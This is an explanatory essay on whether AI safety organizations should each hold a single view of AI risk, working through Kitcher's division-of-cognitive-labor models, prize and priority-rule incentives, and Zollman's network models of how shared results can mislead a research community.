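# Should AI safety organizations each hold one view of the risk? The argument from the division of cognitive labor

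## What does it mean to keep views on AI risk in separate organizations?

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. Some of its researchers work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Others test systems for dangerous abilities, study what happens inside trained models, or draft rules for companies and governments. The field's boundaries are unclear. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, would count any project that aims to reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy, but they observe that many people in the field use the term only for work on catastrophes that future systems might cause. The question of who should work with whom arises mainly among those people, since they disagree a great deal about how worried to be.

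Philosophers of science have studied a more general version of that question under the name "division of cognitive labor," meaning how a research community divides its people among rival approaches to one problem. Several have built models in which a community does better when its members don't all agree too early. Some people in AI safety conclude from this that each organization in their field should hold one view of the risk, and that different organizations should hold different views.

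Most of the organizations in question are outside universities. AI companies do a growing share of the research, along with nonprofits that have more money than universities and can move faster, according to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article on the news site Transformer. Researchers disagree about how many of them work directly on aligning superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Two of them wrote in a 2026 forum post, *PSA*, that almost nobody does. They named one small research center, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals as exceptions, and classed much of the rest of the field as indirect work such as evaluations, risk assessment and policy. One reply put the number at a few hundred. The estimates differ largely because people disagree about how hard alignment is. The people improving today's systems are working on the problem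 if the methods that work on those systems will carry over to much stronger ones, but mostly aren't if the methods will fail.

The disagreement outsiders hear about most is over the probability of catastrophe, or "p(doom)". Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives a range from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy). These numbers are less precise than they look. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists Geoffrey Hinton at about 50%, while Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists him at 10–20% for human extinction. "Doom" covers several outcomes, and a person may well give a different probability for each.

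People who already take the danger seriously also disagree about what to do. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted, to some degree, the story in which a misaligned AI takes control of the world, and two rejected it. Seven wanted regulation, and two said they were unenthusiastic. Six named mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering what a neural network computes) as one of the most promising lines of research, and two spoke against it. Nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an old and influential group with a distinctive outlook, so the real range of views was probably wider than these interviews suggest.

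### Forty researchers and two organizations

Suppose the field has 40 researchers. Twenty put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5% and twenty put it at 50%. There are two organizations, each with room for twenty people.

A risk view is a judgment of how likely AI is to cause catastrophe and how hard that is to prevent. This example uses only the probability, to keep the arithmetic simple. In a segregated field, everyone who puts the probability at 5% works in one organization and everyone who puts it at 50% works in the other, so each organization holds a single risk view that differs from the other's. If each organization instead has ten people of each kind, the field is mixed, meaning that every organization contains the whole range of risk views.

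The average view across the field is 27.5% whether researchers are grouped into organizations by belief or mixed evenly. Every researcher is 22.5 percentage points from that average, so the standard deviation is 22.5 points in both cases. The total variance, 22.5 squared or 506.25, is the sum of the variance between organizations and the variance within them. All of it is between organizations when researchers are grouped by belief, and all of it is within organizations when they are mixed evenly.

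Real fields will fall somewhere in the middle, so it helps to add a case where each organization has fifteen people of one kind and five of the other.

| People of each kind in an organization | Average view in one organization | Average view in the other | Field average | Share of variance between organizations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 0 (segregated) | 5% | 50% | 27.5% | 100% |
| 15 and 5 | 16.25% | 38.75% | 27.5% | 25% |
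| 10 and 10 (mixed) | 27.5% | 27.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

The middle row is a bit surprising. Two organizations with opposite three-to-one majorities would have very different reputations, yet three quarters of the field's disagreement would still be within them. So an organization's public image is weak evidence that its members agree. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the funder Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic, wrote as he was joining that he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the median person there, among both leaders and staff.

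Even if the beliefs in the field as a whole stay the same, it matters how researchers are divided among organizations, mostly because members of an organization make decisions together. Suppose each organization acts on the average view of its members. In the segregated field, one organization acts as if the risk were 5% and the other as if it were 50%. In the mixed field, both act as if it were 27.5%, a number that none of the 40 researchers believes. But a mixed organization could give each camp its own team and budget, and then the two fields might do much the same things. Separate organizations with opposed views can also still publish everything they find and read each other's papers.

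### Believing in an approach and working on it

The example sorts people by what they believe, but a field's progress depends on what they work on. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, illustrated the difference with an invented episode from the history of chemistry. On an April morning in 1787, the evidence stands at 0.51 for the old phlogiston theory and 0.49 for Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. At noon Lavoisier performs an experiment and the numbers swap. If all chemists follow the evidence, they all work on the phlogiston theory before noon and all switch to Lavoisier's once the news reaches them. Kitcher thought a ruler in charge of these scientists would consider this a bad use of them, because with the evidence so close, some should work on each theory.

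An obvious reply, for which Kitcher cited the philosopher Larry Laudan, is to separate belief from pursuit. Believing in an approach here means thinking it is the most promising one, and pursuing it means working on it. All the chemists could believe in the better-supported theory while some kept working on its rival, and the community would lose nothing by their agreement. The difficulty, for Kitcher, is that someone who wants true beliefs seems to have good reason to work on the theory most likely to be true. Working on the weaker theory starts to look rational only when that person is considered as part of a community in which others are working on the stronger one.

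The gap between believing in an approach and pursuing it is easy to find in AI safety, where researchers evidently work on the same approach with different attitudes toward it. In McLean's interviews, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, put mechanistic interpretability in the "big if true" category, which suggests something like a long shot. Evan Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, found it hard to imagine succeeding without it.

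A risk view also differs from a bet, which is a research approach or strategy that an organization commits to before anyone knows whether it will work. Knowing how frightened people are does not tell anyone which bet they will make, as events in September 2026 showed. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, left the industry altogether, and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reported that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but did not call it fake. Hubinger publicly agreed about the danger, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, all while leading alignment research there. In the same week, Axios reported, Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's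 board and its safety committee, having written that without more robust alignment he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently.

These three pessimists made very different choices about what to do. The choice depends on other beliefs, about what a competitor would do or how much an insider can change. As Fortune (2026) summarized it, the usual argument for building the technology oneself is that no rival company would act as responsibly. The heads of several companies seem to reason similarly. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have mentioned risks of about 10–25% and have kept building AI.

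People with opposed expectations can also support the same bet. Members of two camps wrote Asterisk's 2025 essay *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* together. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-forecasters expect AI to transform the world within about a decade, and *The Economics of p(doom)* lists Kokotajlo's estimate of doom as 70%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slow change, like the spread of electricity or the internet. Yet they all endorsed investment in interpretability, in methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and in independent audits. They gave this work different weight. Kokotajlo's camp thinks alignment is vital for very advanced systems because other safeguards will fail, while Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in those safeguards. Endorsing research also takes less commitment than spending a career on it. Still, a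 funder would have trouble telling the two camps apart from their lists of recommended work alone.

This means that grouping the 40 researchers by their view of the risk may do little to change the spread of bets. All 40 could be working on interpretability, in two organizations with sharply opposed forecasts. Or the 20 pessimists alone could be pursuing four different bets.

### Three claims

The case for separate organizations usually arrives as one thought, but it contains three claims.

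- Claim A: the field should spread its effort over rival approaches.
- Claim B: differences of belief are a good way to keep the effort spread.
- Claim C: people who differ should work in separate organizations.

One can accept A and reject B. A funder who wants four bets can hire people for each without asking what they think the probability of catastrophe is. People do good work on projects they doubt, particularly if they are paid or the project is interesting. The best argument for B is probably that believers have more stamina. Kitcher pointed to the geologist Alexander du Toit, who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when physical arguments seemed to have ruled it out. It is hard to picture a hired sceptic persisting that long. But it is unclear how much stamina AI safety bets require, or whether paying people is enough to sustain it, so someone could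 reasonably doubt B.

Accepting B while rejecting C is, if anything, more natural. Differences of belief might be what keeps a field exploring, and the people who differ might still do best in the same organization. Some research on diversity points this way. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, describe groups in which one member gets stuck and another, who approaches the problem differently, carries on from there. Members can only do that if they see each other's work. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) argues that disagreement can improve results in complex and uncertain AI development tasks, even those not considered subjective. That lends some support to B but doesn't bear directly on C, because the disagreement it recommends could take place within one organization or between two.

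Someone could also want separate organizations for reasons unrelated to variety, such as having fewer meetings about strategy. That argument for C would not depend on the division of cognitive labor.

The argument for segregation starts from the premise that nobody knows which approach to AI safety will work, and that a good one may look bad for years first. People who work side by side tend to converge in their opinions, so in a mixed organization an unpopular approach is likely to lose its defenders before anyone has tried it properly. An organization whose members share a view can test its approach without having to defend it again internally every few months. Several such organizations, each with a different view, would keep different approaches going until there were results to choose by. The argument also draws support from the Zollman effect, the finding that in some models a community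 whose members see fewer of each other's results is more often right in the end.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that colleagues' opinions converge. Carlsmith takes that possibility seriously, describing people in general as "quite epistemically permeable" and an AI company as a possible echo chamber. But people who already mostly agree also influence each other, which would gradually remove their remaining doubts. When McLean asked what mistakes the AI safety community had made, common answers included being too insular and showing too little independent thought. More mixing would seem to reduce insularity, but independent thought may need more distance, and it isn't obvious from whom.

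People have made the case for segregation in AI safety mostly in forum posts and by analogy with science, rather than with a worked-out model of AI safety organizations. The paper by Singer and Garzino Demo uses the same family of models to study how to build teams of AI agents. They argue that diverse groups keep pursuing rival hypotheses for longer when they consist of "semi-independent clusters". This seems to give claim C only limited support, because organizations, unlike clusters of software agents, may have to meet a payroll or sell a product, and these pressures may lead them to abandon a hypothesis their members still believe.

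## When should a research community split its effort between rival approaches?

Claim A, that a field should spread its effort over rival approaches, isn't true of every field. A field may be too small, or one approach may be so far ahead that work on the others is wasted. Kitcher worked out conditions under which a field does better by spreading its effort, and they are simple enough to check by hand.

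In the example of the chemists of 1787, everyone changed sides when the probability of Lavoisier's theory rose from 0.49 to 0.51. Suppose it is worth 1 to the community if everyone has worked on the true theory, and −1 if everyone has worked on the false one. Putting everyone on the leading theory then has an expected value of 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02. A divided community can't score 1, because some members will have worked on a false theory. But it can settle the dispute if one theory overcomes its known problems and the other fails to, despite a fair trial. Suppose a settled dispute is worth 0.5 and an unsettled one 0. Dividing is then better whenever the chance of settling the dispute is above 4%.

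This depends on the evidence being close. When the evidence favors one approach by 0.9 to 0.1, the same values make unanimity worth 0.8, and division is worth less than that even if it is certain to settle the matter. Kitcher welcomed a few holdouts even in lopsided cases. By the 1790s Joseph Priestley was one of a handful of chemists still trying to revive the phlogiston theory. This was probably unreasonable of him, but it did chemistry no harm, because a large community loses very little when a handful of its members pursue an unlikely theory.

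Kitcher was interested in the gap between two distributions of scientists. One results when each scientist does what is rational for someone who wants to find the truth. The other gives the community its best chance of finding it. When the two differ, a community of perfectly rational scientists does worse than it could.

### The best split

Kitcher imagined a molecule whose structure many chemists want to know. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess at the structure and build physical models. They all agree that crystallography is the better method, so they all use it. They never find the structure, because in this example only guessing and building models would have worked.

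Each method has a return function, the probability that it succeeds as a function of how many people work on it. One of the functions that Kitcher considered is

p(1 − e^(−kn))

where n is the number of people on the method, p is the chance that it would succeed with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly it responds to effort. Returns diminish from the start. With k = 0.05, each new person closes about 5% of the remaining distance to p.

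Let crystallography have the ceiling p1 and guesswork the lower ceiling p2, and let the community have N people, n of them on crystallography. If the two methods cannot both work, the chance that the community succeeds is the sum of the two return functions:

p1(1 − e^(−kn)) + p2(1 − e^(−k(N − n)))

This sum is largest when one more person would add as much to either method, so that

p1·e^(−kn) = p2·e^(−k(N − n))

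Taking logarithms and solving for n gives

n = (kN + ln p1 − ln p2) / 2k

If this is N or more, everyone should do crystallography, so splitting is worthwhile only if ln p1 − ln p2 is less than kN. The community should split if it is large enough, if the methods respond quickly enough to effort, or if the methods are similarly promising. Strength in one of these can make up for a shortfall in another.

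Suppose p1 is 0.5, p2 is 0.2 and k is 0.05. The difference of the logarithms is about 0.92. For a community of 100, kN is 5, well above that, and the best split puts about 59 people on crystallography and 41 on the other method. The community then succeeds with probability 0.65, against 0.50 if everyone does crystallography. Putting 41 people on a method with at best a one-in-five chance helps because they would have added very little as crystallographers.

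In a community of ten, kN = 0.5, which is below 0.92, so all ten should do crystallography. In this example, the twentieth person is the first who should try guesswork. The table also includes a community of 40, the size of the imaginary AI safety field with two organizations. It also shows how people would divide if they were competing for a prize.

| Researchers | Best split (crystallography–guesswork) | Chance of success | Chance if all do crystallography | Split among prize-seekers | Their chance of success |
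|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10–0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 10–0 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 29–11 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 40–0 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 59–41 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 79–21 | 0.62 |

Claim A is therefore weak for a small field, since forty people gain less than four percentage points by splitting. A third method with a ceiling of 0.1 should get nobody until the field has nearly 50 people, so a field that splits its effort should not always work on every method. Estimates of how many people work directly on aligning superintelligent AI vary so much that this example would support very different advice at the low and high ends of the range.

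Whether to split depends as much on k as on the community's size. If k were 0.2, ten people would be enough to justify a split of seven to three. Some theoretical work on alignment may be like this, with one or two people finding most of what there is to find.

Other work may need a critical mass of people. Kitcher modeled this case with a return function that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Suppose a method needs 60 people to reach its ceiling. In a field of 40, the 29–11 split that was best in the previous example succeeds with probability 0.26, while putting everyone on crystallography gives 0.37. With returns of this shape, a field no larger than one method needs should concentrate on the better method, and a field more than twice that size should certainly divide. A small field whose approaches all require big teams and a lot of computing power therefore has good reason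 to pick one.

### How prize-seekers divide themselves

Calculating the best split doesn't make researchers follow it. A chemist who wants to be on the team that finds the answer will join the crystallographers even if there are already 99 of them, because that team has about a 0.50 chance of success and someone guessing alone has about a 0.01 chance.

Kitcher compared these chemists with a community of egoists who care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone who worked on it has an equal chance of the prize. A person's chance of winning is therefore the method's chance of success divided by the number of people working on it, which makes a crowded method less attractive. In the community of 100, people stop wanting to switch at 79 to 21. The community then succeeds with probability 0.62, most of the way from 0.50 to the best possible 0.65. (A shortcut in the paper, dividing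 people in proportion to the two ceilings, would give 71 to 29, but it only works when methods respond faster to effort than these do.)

Too many people still do crystallography, because prize-seekers consider their average share of the chance of success rather than how much one more person adds to the community's chance. With 79 people in crystallography and 21 in the rival approach, a crystallographer has a 0.0062 chance of the prize and would have a 0.0061 chance after switching, so they have no reason to move. But the switch would add about seven times as much to the community's chance of success as it took away.

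In a field of 40 people, the community would like 11 to try guesswork, but the prize leads nobody to switch because the first to do so would reduce their own chance of winning. With these numbers, the prize first gives someone a reason to switch when the field has 47 people, although the community would want someone on guesswork once it has 20. The problem is worse when an approach needs a critical mass of researchers, because one person switching alone would achieve almost nothing, though a whole laboratory switching together might make progress.

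The priority rule in science resembles this prize. It gives all or nearly all of the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the race was. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explained the rule as a way to allocate researchers that suits cases where a second success adds little to the benefit of the first.

Suppose that in the molecule example both methods might work, independently of each other. Finding the structure twice is no better than finding it once, so the best split is the one that makes it most likely that at least one method succeeds, and it moves from 59–41 to 64–36. If chemists earned credit for whatever they added to their own method's chance of success, they would stay at 59–41, where an extra person would raise either method's chance by the same amount. A rule that rewards only the winner draws more people to the stronger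 method, as Romero (2017) explains in *Novelty vs. Replicability*. That is the right direction in this case, but the rule could push them too far.

Romero objects that the first person to announce a result may not have contributed anything. Scientists at the company Amgen tried to reproduce the findings of 53 landmark papers in preclinical cancer research and succeeded for 11% of them. Other researchers had cited the papers Amgen failed to reproduce about as often as the rest. The priority rule rewards scientists when they publish, before anyone has repeated the experiment, so it can efficiently direct researchers toward false findings.

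Credit also depends on who hears about a discovery. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, simulated cases in which two scientists make the same discovery and the news spreads through a network of colleagues, each of whom credits whichever discoverer they hear of first. When members of a long-established group competed with members of a group that entered the field later, they won about 42% of the time, lost about 17%, and tied in the rest. Rubin and Schneider then let scientists choose between two research programs based on where they expected to get credit. A community of 100 that started at its best split, 70 to 30, soon drifted away from it.

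### Is there a prize in AI safety?

A comparable reward is hard to find in AI safety. Researchers who publish do compete for ordinary scientific credit, and someone who invents a useful interpretability technique will want to be first with it. But this credit rewards small steps, and probably attracts people to approaches where small steps come quickly. There is no obvious prize for solving the whole problem, shared among the people whose approach worked. Employees of AI companies draw a salary whichever approach works. And if somebody does make superintelligent AI safe, everyone benefits, including people who spent their careers on other approaches.

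De Langhe and Greiff (2010) argued in *Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour* that Kitcher's prize makes sense only if all the scientists share a standard, meaning a common view of which problems matter and what would solve them. If there are several standards, the community splits into clusters. Members of a cluster still compete with each other, but they all gain when more people join, because solving a problem brings more recognition when more people care about it. Clusters therefore become more attractive as they grow, whereas in Kitcher's model an approach becomes less attractive as more scientists join it.

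AI safety looks more like the case with several standards. People who expect alignment to be very hard are unlikely to reward work on today's systems. If De Langhe and Greiff are right, the desire for recognition might well lead researchers to converge on the same approach.

So the field probably can't rely on ambition to spread its effort, and someone may have to spread it deliberately. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argued that institutions already do a good deal of this in science, and that it is best done when they train and hire people, because a scientist who changes methods later always loses something. A large funder of AI safety research is a bit like the ruler in the phlogiston story, except that the ruler could judge the merits of every theory without error.

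### What the calculation assumes

That difference is the basis of the best-known criticism of these models. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, pointed out that the scientists in the models know how many people are working on each project and what its return function is, while real scientists usually know neither.

Muldoon and Weisberg simulated 500 scientists choosing between two projects that differed only in difficulty, to see how much the first kind of knowledge matters. Each scientist was rewarded for what they added to a project's chance of success. The simulation placed the scientists on a square grid 35 units across and varied how far each could see. When all could see what everyone else was doing, most chose the harder project, which needed more people. When they could see no further than 12 units, most chose the easier project,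 and below 7 units, nobody worked on the harder one. Scientists who can't see how crowded the easier project is will overestimate what they would add to it.

AI safety researchers may know roughly what the main groups are doing, but company research is partly secret, and it isn't clear that anyone has an accurate count of how many people work on each approach. This seems a serious problem for the idea that self-interest will lead researchers to divide their effort well.

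The other criticism comes from Muldoon and Weisberg, who doubted that a project has an objective chance of success such as 0.25. Phlogiston chemistry was never going to explain combustion, so its chance was zero all along. The numbers in a return function must then be somebody's degrees of confidence, which will differ from person to person, as they plainly do in AI safety.

Muldoon and Weisberg still thought that scientific communities are often right to hedge, and the worked example suggests why. In the community of 100, any split with between 45 and 75 people on crystallography succeeds with probability at least 0.63. Even a ruler who mixed up the two methods, and put 41 people on crystallography and 59 on guesswork, would have a 0.63 chance of success. A ruler who made the same mistake and put everyone on one method would have a 0.20 chance. Not knowing the odds makes the best split harder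 to find, but it is also a strong reason to split. The exact figures depend on one choice of return function and shouldn't be relied on much, but the general point requires only that returns diminish and that the field is big enough.

The assumption that the two methods cannot both work also makes the case for splitting look stronger. If they succeed or fail independently, the best split for 100 people gives a 0.57 chance of success rather than 0.65, so the gain over concentrating falls from 15 percentage points to 7. If guesswork could succeed only where crystallography would have succeeded anyway, the gain would disappear. Two approaches to alignment might fail together if both depend on today's methods carrying over to much stronger systems, and dividing researchers between them would then protect the field less than it seemed to.

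Kitcher also assumed that people can recognize a correct answer when they find one, which may not be true of alignment. His model best fits races to a definite finish, like the race to find the structure of DNA. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, thought that most research is different, because one group's discovery usually gives the others something to build on rather than ending the contest.

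The list of approaches is also fixed. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) objects that new theories come from the same labor that develops the old ones, so a community has to keep some people off existing theories to look for new ones. This matters in a field where the approach that eventually works may not exist yet. The paper also cites a warning from the economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf that if a theory becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, a community that starts out divided may still end up locked in to one theory, possibly the worse one.

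### Dividing the work without disagreeing

In the worked example, all 100 chemists think crystallography is the better method, and they agree on how much better. They should still divide 59 to 41, and a ruler could assign them to the two methods. The prize-seekers divide 79 to 21 with identical beliefs, because their goals differ from the truth-seekers'. The model therefore supports claim A for a large enough field, but it doesn't support claim B, that differences of belief are a good way to keep effort spread.

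Differences of belief might still divide the effort in practice. Viola cites the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who observed that scientists often disagree about which method is most likely to work, and that this alone might spread them across methods even if each pursues only the one they think likeliest to reach the truth. The field would then need neither a ruler nor a prize to divide its effort. But the split would depend on how many scientists happen to favor each method, and a large majority can favor the same one. Viola adds that scientists may all agree on the wrong method.

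Muldoon and Weisberg simulated 500 scientists who were fully informed about who was doing what but had different beliefs, correct on average, about how easy each project was. A small amount of disagreement put 1% of them on the wrong project, and a large amount put 7% there, with too many on the easier one. The reward they were responding to already spread them well, so disagreement could only make the split worse. When the scientists also had poor information about what others were doing, disagreement sometimes improved the split, because some of them overestimated the harder project's prospects and joined it, which happened to offset the effect of the poor information.

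In a field of only 50 scientists, the error was the opposite. Disagreement kept too many of them on the harder, less popular project, and about 17% of the field should have been on the easier one instead.

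## Can sharing results too freely lead a community to the wrong answer?

The chemists in Kitcher's example divide themselves between two methods once, and nothing they learn later changes their choice. Real researchers read each other's results and switch approaches. Good results attract people to an approach, and bad results can leave nobody working on it. Whether a community ends up with the right approach may then depend on which researchers see which results.

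The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this question with a model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. It is built on a bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces two machines that pay out at different rates, and can learn a machine's rate only by playing it. Checking the machine that looks worse takes time away from playing the one that looks better. In the research version, the machines are methods, and the players are several researchers who can see some of each other's results.

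### Four medical researchers

Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) starts with four medical researchers, A, B, C and D. They know the success rate of an established treatment but are unsure about a new one, which is in fact better. They think the probability that the new one is better is 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, respectively. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so C and D test the new one while A and B stay with the old one. Work on the old treatment produces no evidence about the new one.

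C and D each run an experiment, and both get an unlucky result, one that has probability 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, each such result multiplies a person's odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. D started with odds of 0.66 to 0.34, about 1.94, and the two results bring them down to 0.86, a probability of 0.46. C ends at 0.32, B at 0.30 and A at 0.18. Everyone now thinks the new treatment is probably worse, so nobody tests it again, and only a test could change their minds. The chance of this happening in the first round is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

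If D had not heard about C's result, D would still have put the probability at about 0.56 and run another experiment. All four reasoned correctly from real evidence, but the community abandoned the better treatment because they all saw the same evidence at once.

This calculation extends Zollman's example by letting the four continue under the same rules for as long as anyone is willing to test. If everyone sees all the results, the chance that all four eventually give up on the new treatment is 4/9, or 44%. If each sees only their own results, C gives up once bad results outnumber good ones by one, which happens with probability 2/3, and D gives up once the margin is two, which happens with probability 4/9. The chance that both give up is 8/27, about 30%. Otherwise, at least one of them becomes practically certain that the new treatment is better and can then tell the others.

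The same arithmetic works for two organizations of two people each, who share results with their colleague and with nobody else.

| Who sees whose results | Chance that testing of the better treatment ends for good |
|---|---|
| Everyone sees everything | 44% |
| Two organizations, A with B and C with D | 44% |
| Two organizations, each with one believer (C or D) and one doubter (A or B) | 30% |
| Nobody sees anyone else's results | 30% |

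In this example, sorting people by belief gains nothing. The two believers are in the same organization, so each sees the other's unlucky results, and the doubters' organization never tests the new treatment. Putting the believers in different organizations gives the treatment two separate chances.

One example with four people can't establish much, and this one assumes that researchers respond to experiments but not to their colleagues' opinions. The case for segregation relies mostly on colleagues influencing each other. If colleagues instead averaged their opinions before starting, pairing A with D and B with C would leave one organization at 0.495 and the other at exactly 0.5, so neither would have a reason to test. Mixing did well in the table only because C and D kept their opinions while working with a doubter.

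### From a ring to all-to-all

Zollman's simulations use the same kind of learning with larger groups. The old method succeeds 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief that the new method is better. In each round, they run 1,000 trials of whichever method they think is better, then update on their own results and their neighbors'. A run ends when everyone is using the old method or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

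Zollman compared three networks, running each 10,000 times at each size. On a ring, researchers see only the results of the person on either side. A wheel is a ring in which one member also exchanges results with everyone. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. Researchers on the ring found the better method most often, followed by those on the wheel and then those in the complete network. Reruns of the simulation with ten researchers give success rates of about 97% on the ring and 89% in the complete network.

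The ranking was reversed for speed. Complete networks reached the right answer much sooner, and adding people made them even faster but made rings slower.

Zollman then tested every possible network of up to six people. Density, the share of possible links that exist, was the best predictor of success, and sparser networks did better. Comparing the complete six-person network with the most reliable one suggested why. After a disappointing round, about four times as many people changed methods in the complete network. When only one person was still testing the new method, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody testing it a round later, because its members' beliefs were less firm.

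Networks also did better when they were less clustered, meaning that a person's contacts tended not to be in contact with each other. This result is less famous but matters more for organizations, whose members more or less all talk to each other. A field made up of a few close-knit organizations with little contact between them may be sparse overall, but it is still highly clustered, unlike the sparse networks that did best.

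In all these runs, the new method was the better one. When the old method is better, every network eventually settles on it, and sharing only speeds this up. Limiting information therefore protects a community against abandoning a better new method, but it slows the community down whether or not the new method is better.

### Stubborn researchers

Zollman returned to the model in 2010 with a second way to maintain variety. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes each researcher's belief about a success rate in this version as a beta distribution, a curve over all the possible rates. Its two parameters work like a tally of imaginary past successes and failures. Someone with a tally of 3 successes and 1 failure expects a method to succeed 75% of the time. So does someone with a tally of 3,000 and 1,000, but the second person needs much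 more evidence to change their estimate.

When Zollman drew the starting tallies from between 0 and 4, so that a single round of 1,000 trials far outweighed them, the ring did best again. Zollman then raised the upper limit for groups of seven. Raising it to 1,000 changed little. At about 3,000, where the average starting belief counts for as much as three rounds of a person's own experiments, the ring, the wheel and the complete network did about equally well. Far above that, the order reversed and the complete network was clearly the best.

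Stubborn people keep testing a method after a bad round, so showing everyone the bad round does little harm. But on a ring, too little evidence reaches stubborn people to overcome their initial beliefs. Many of these groups had not agreed on either method after 10,000 rounds, which Zollman counted as failure.

Limited information and stubborn beliefs each help, but the two together are worse than either alone. Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, meaning a range of approaches that lasts long enough for each to be tested and then gives way to agreement. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) measures this diversity in a simulation of researchers whose AI tool shows them the best approach found so far. It adds up how much their approaches differ from the start of a run until they converge. Wu and O'Connor (2021) compare practical ways to promote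 transient diversity and warn that these can also do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works.

Zollman found that a community should not combine stubborn beliefs with limited communication. An organization whose members all think alike will probably hold its beliefs firmly, so it would have both features if it also heard little from outside. AI safety may already have plenty of stubbornness. People who have seen much the same public evidence still disagree enormously about the risk, which suggests that their initial beliefs strongly influence their conclusions. The comparison is loose, because a view of the risk isn't a belief about which approach works, but in Zollman's model a community of stubborn people does better with more sharing.

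### The ulcer case

Philosophers usually illustrate the Zollman effect with peptic ulcers, as Zollman did in 2010. In the standard history, as Šešelja and Straßer summarize it in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, researchers spent decades investigating two possible causes, stomach acid and bacteria. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, published a study of more than 1,000 people and reported no bacteria in their stomachs. After that, work on the bacterial hypothesis largely stopped. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with success, but he could not get his results published and eventually had to pay a fine.

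Palmer was wrong because the stain used in the study shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall implicated *Helicobacter pylori* in 1984, but general acceptance came only with a consensus at the US National Institutes of Health in 1994, according to *Quantifying Evidence for Competing Biomedical Hypotheses using Large Language Models*. In Zollman's interpretation, each scientist behaved sensibly, but medicine lost about 30 years because the same misleading study convinced too many of them.

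Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked this against the English-language ulcer literature of the decade before Palmer's paper, using digital text analysis. They found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and others had failed to replicate their findings. Treatments aimed at acid, including an operation that cut the nerve controlling its secretion, seemed to work. Many doctors also thought ulcers had several causes, among them stress and personality, so they weren't choosing between two options. Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will easily find a better example of harm from too much sharing.

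Their criticism seems right about Palmer. The earlier failures to replicate may instead have spread too widely and misled researchers, though nobody appears to have shown that they did. The case also fits the model badly because a misleading result in the model is bad luck, which more trials will probably correct. Palmer's sample was large, and examining another thousand patients with the same stain would have given the same wrong answer. Warren saw the bacteria after using a different stain.

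### How hard the problem has to be

Zollman had written that the ring is more reliable than the complete network at every setting. Rosenstock and colleagues tested this by simulating both networks at least 10,000 times at each of many settings. They varied the better method's success rate from 0.501 to 0.7, the trials per round from 1 to 6,000 and the number of researchers from 4 to 100. Over most of that range they found no difference in reliability. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage was below two percentage points at a success rate of 0.51 and gone at 0.525.

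The original gap of 0.001 is so small that someone who tries the better method 1,000 times gets a misleading result, fewer than 500 successes, about 46% of the time. That figure falls to about 25% with a success rate of 0.51 and about 5% with 0.525. When misleading results are rare, a community has little need for protection from them.

A larger community helps in the same way, because a large group that shares everything is in effect running one very large experiment. With 100 researchers and the original tiny gap, the complete network succeeded in 99.12% of runs and the ring in 100%. The complete network took 20 rounds on average and the ring took 1,977, so the ring needed almost a hundred times as long to raise the success rate by less than one percentage point.

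The effect therefore occurs in the model only on hard problems, where the methods are nearly equal, the researchers are few and each round brings little data. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw it reverse in this model. But they thought it odd to respond to a shortage of data by giving people less of it, and preferred other remedies, such as higher standards of evidence or researchers who keep exploring methods that look worse.

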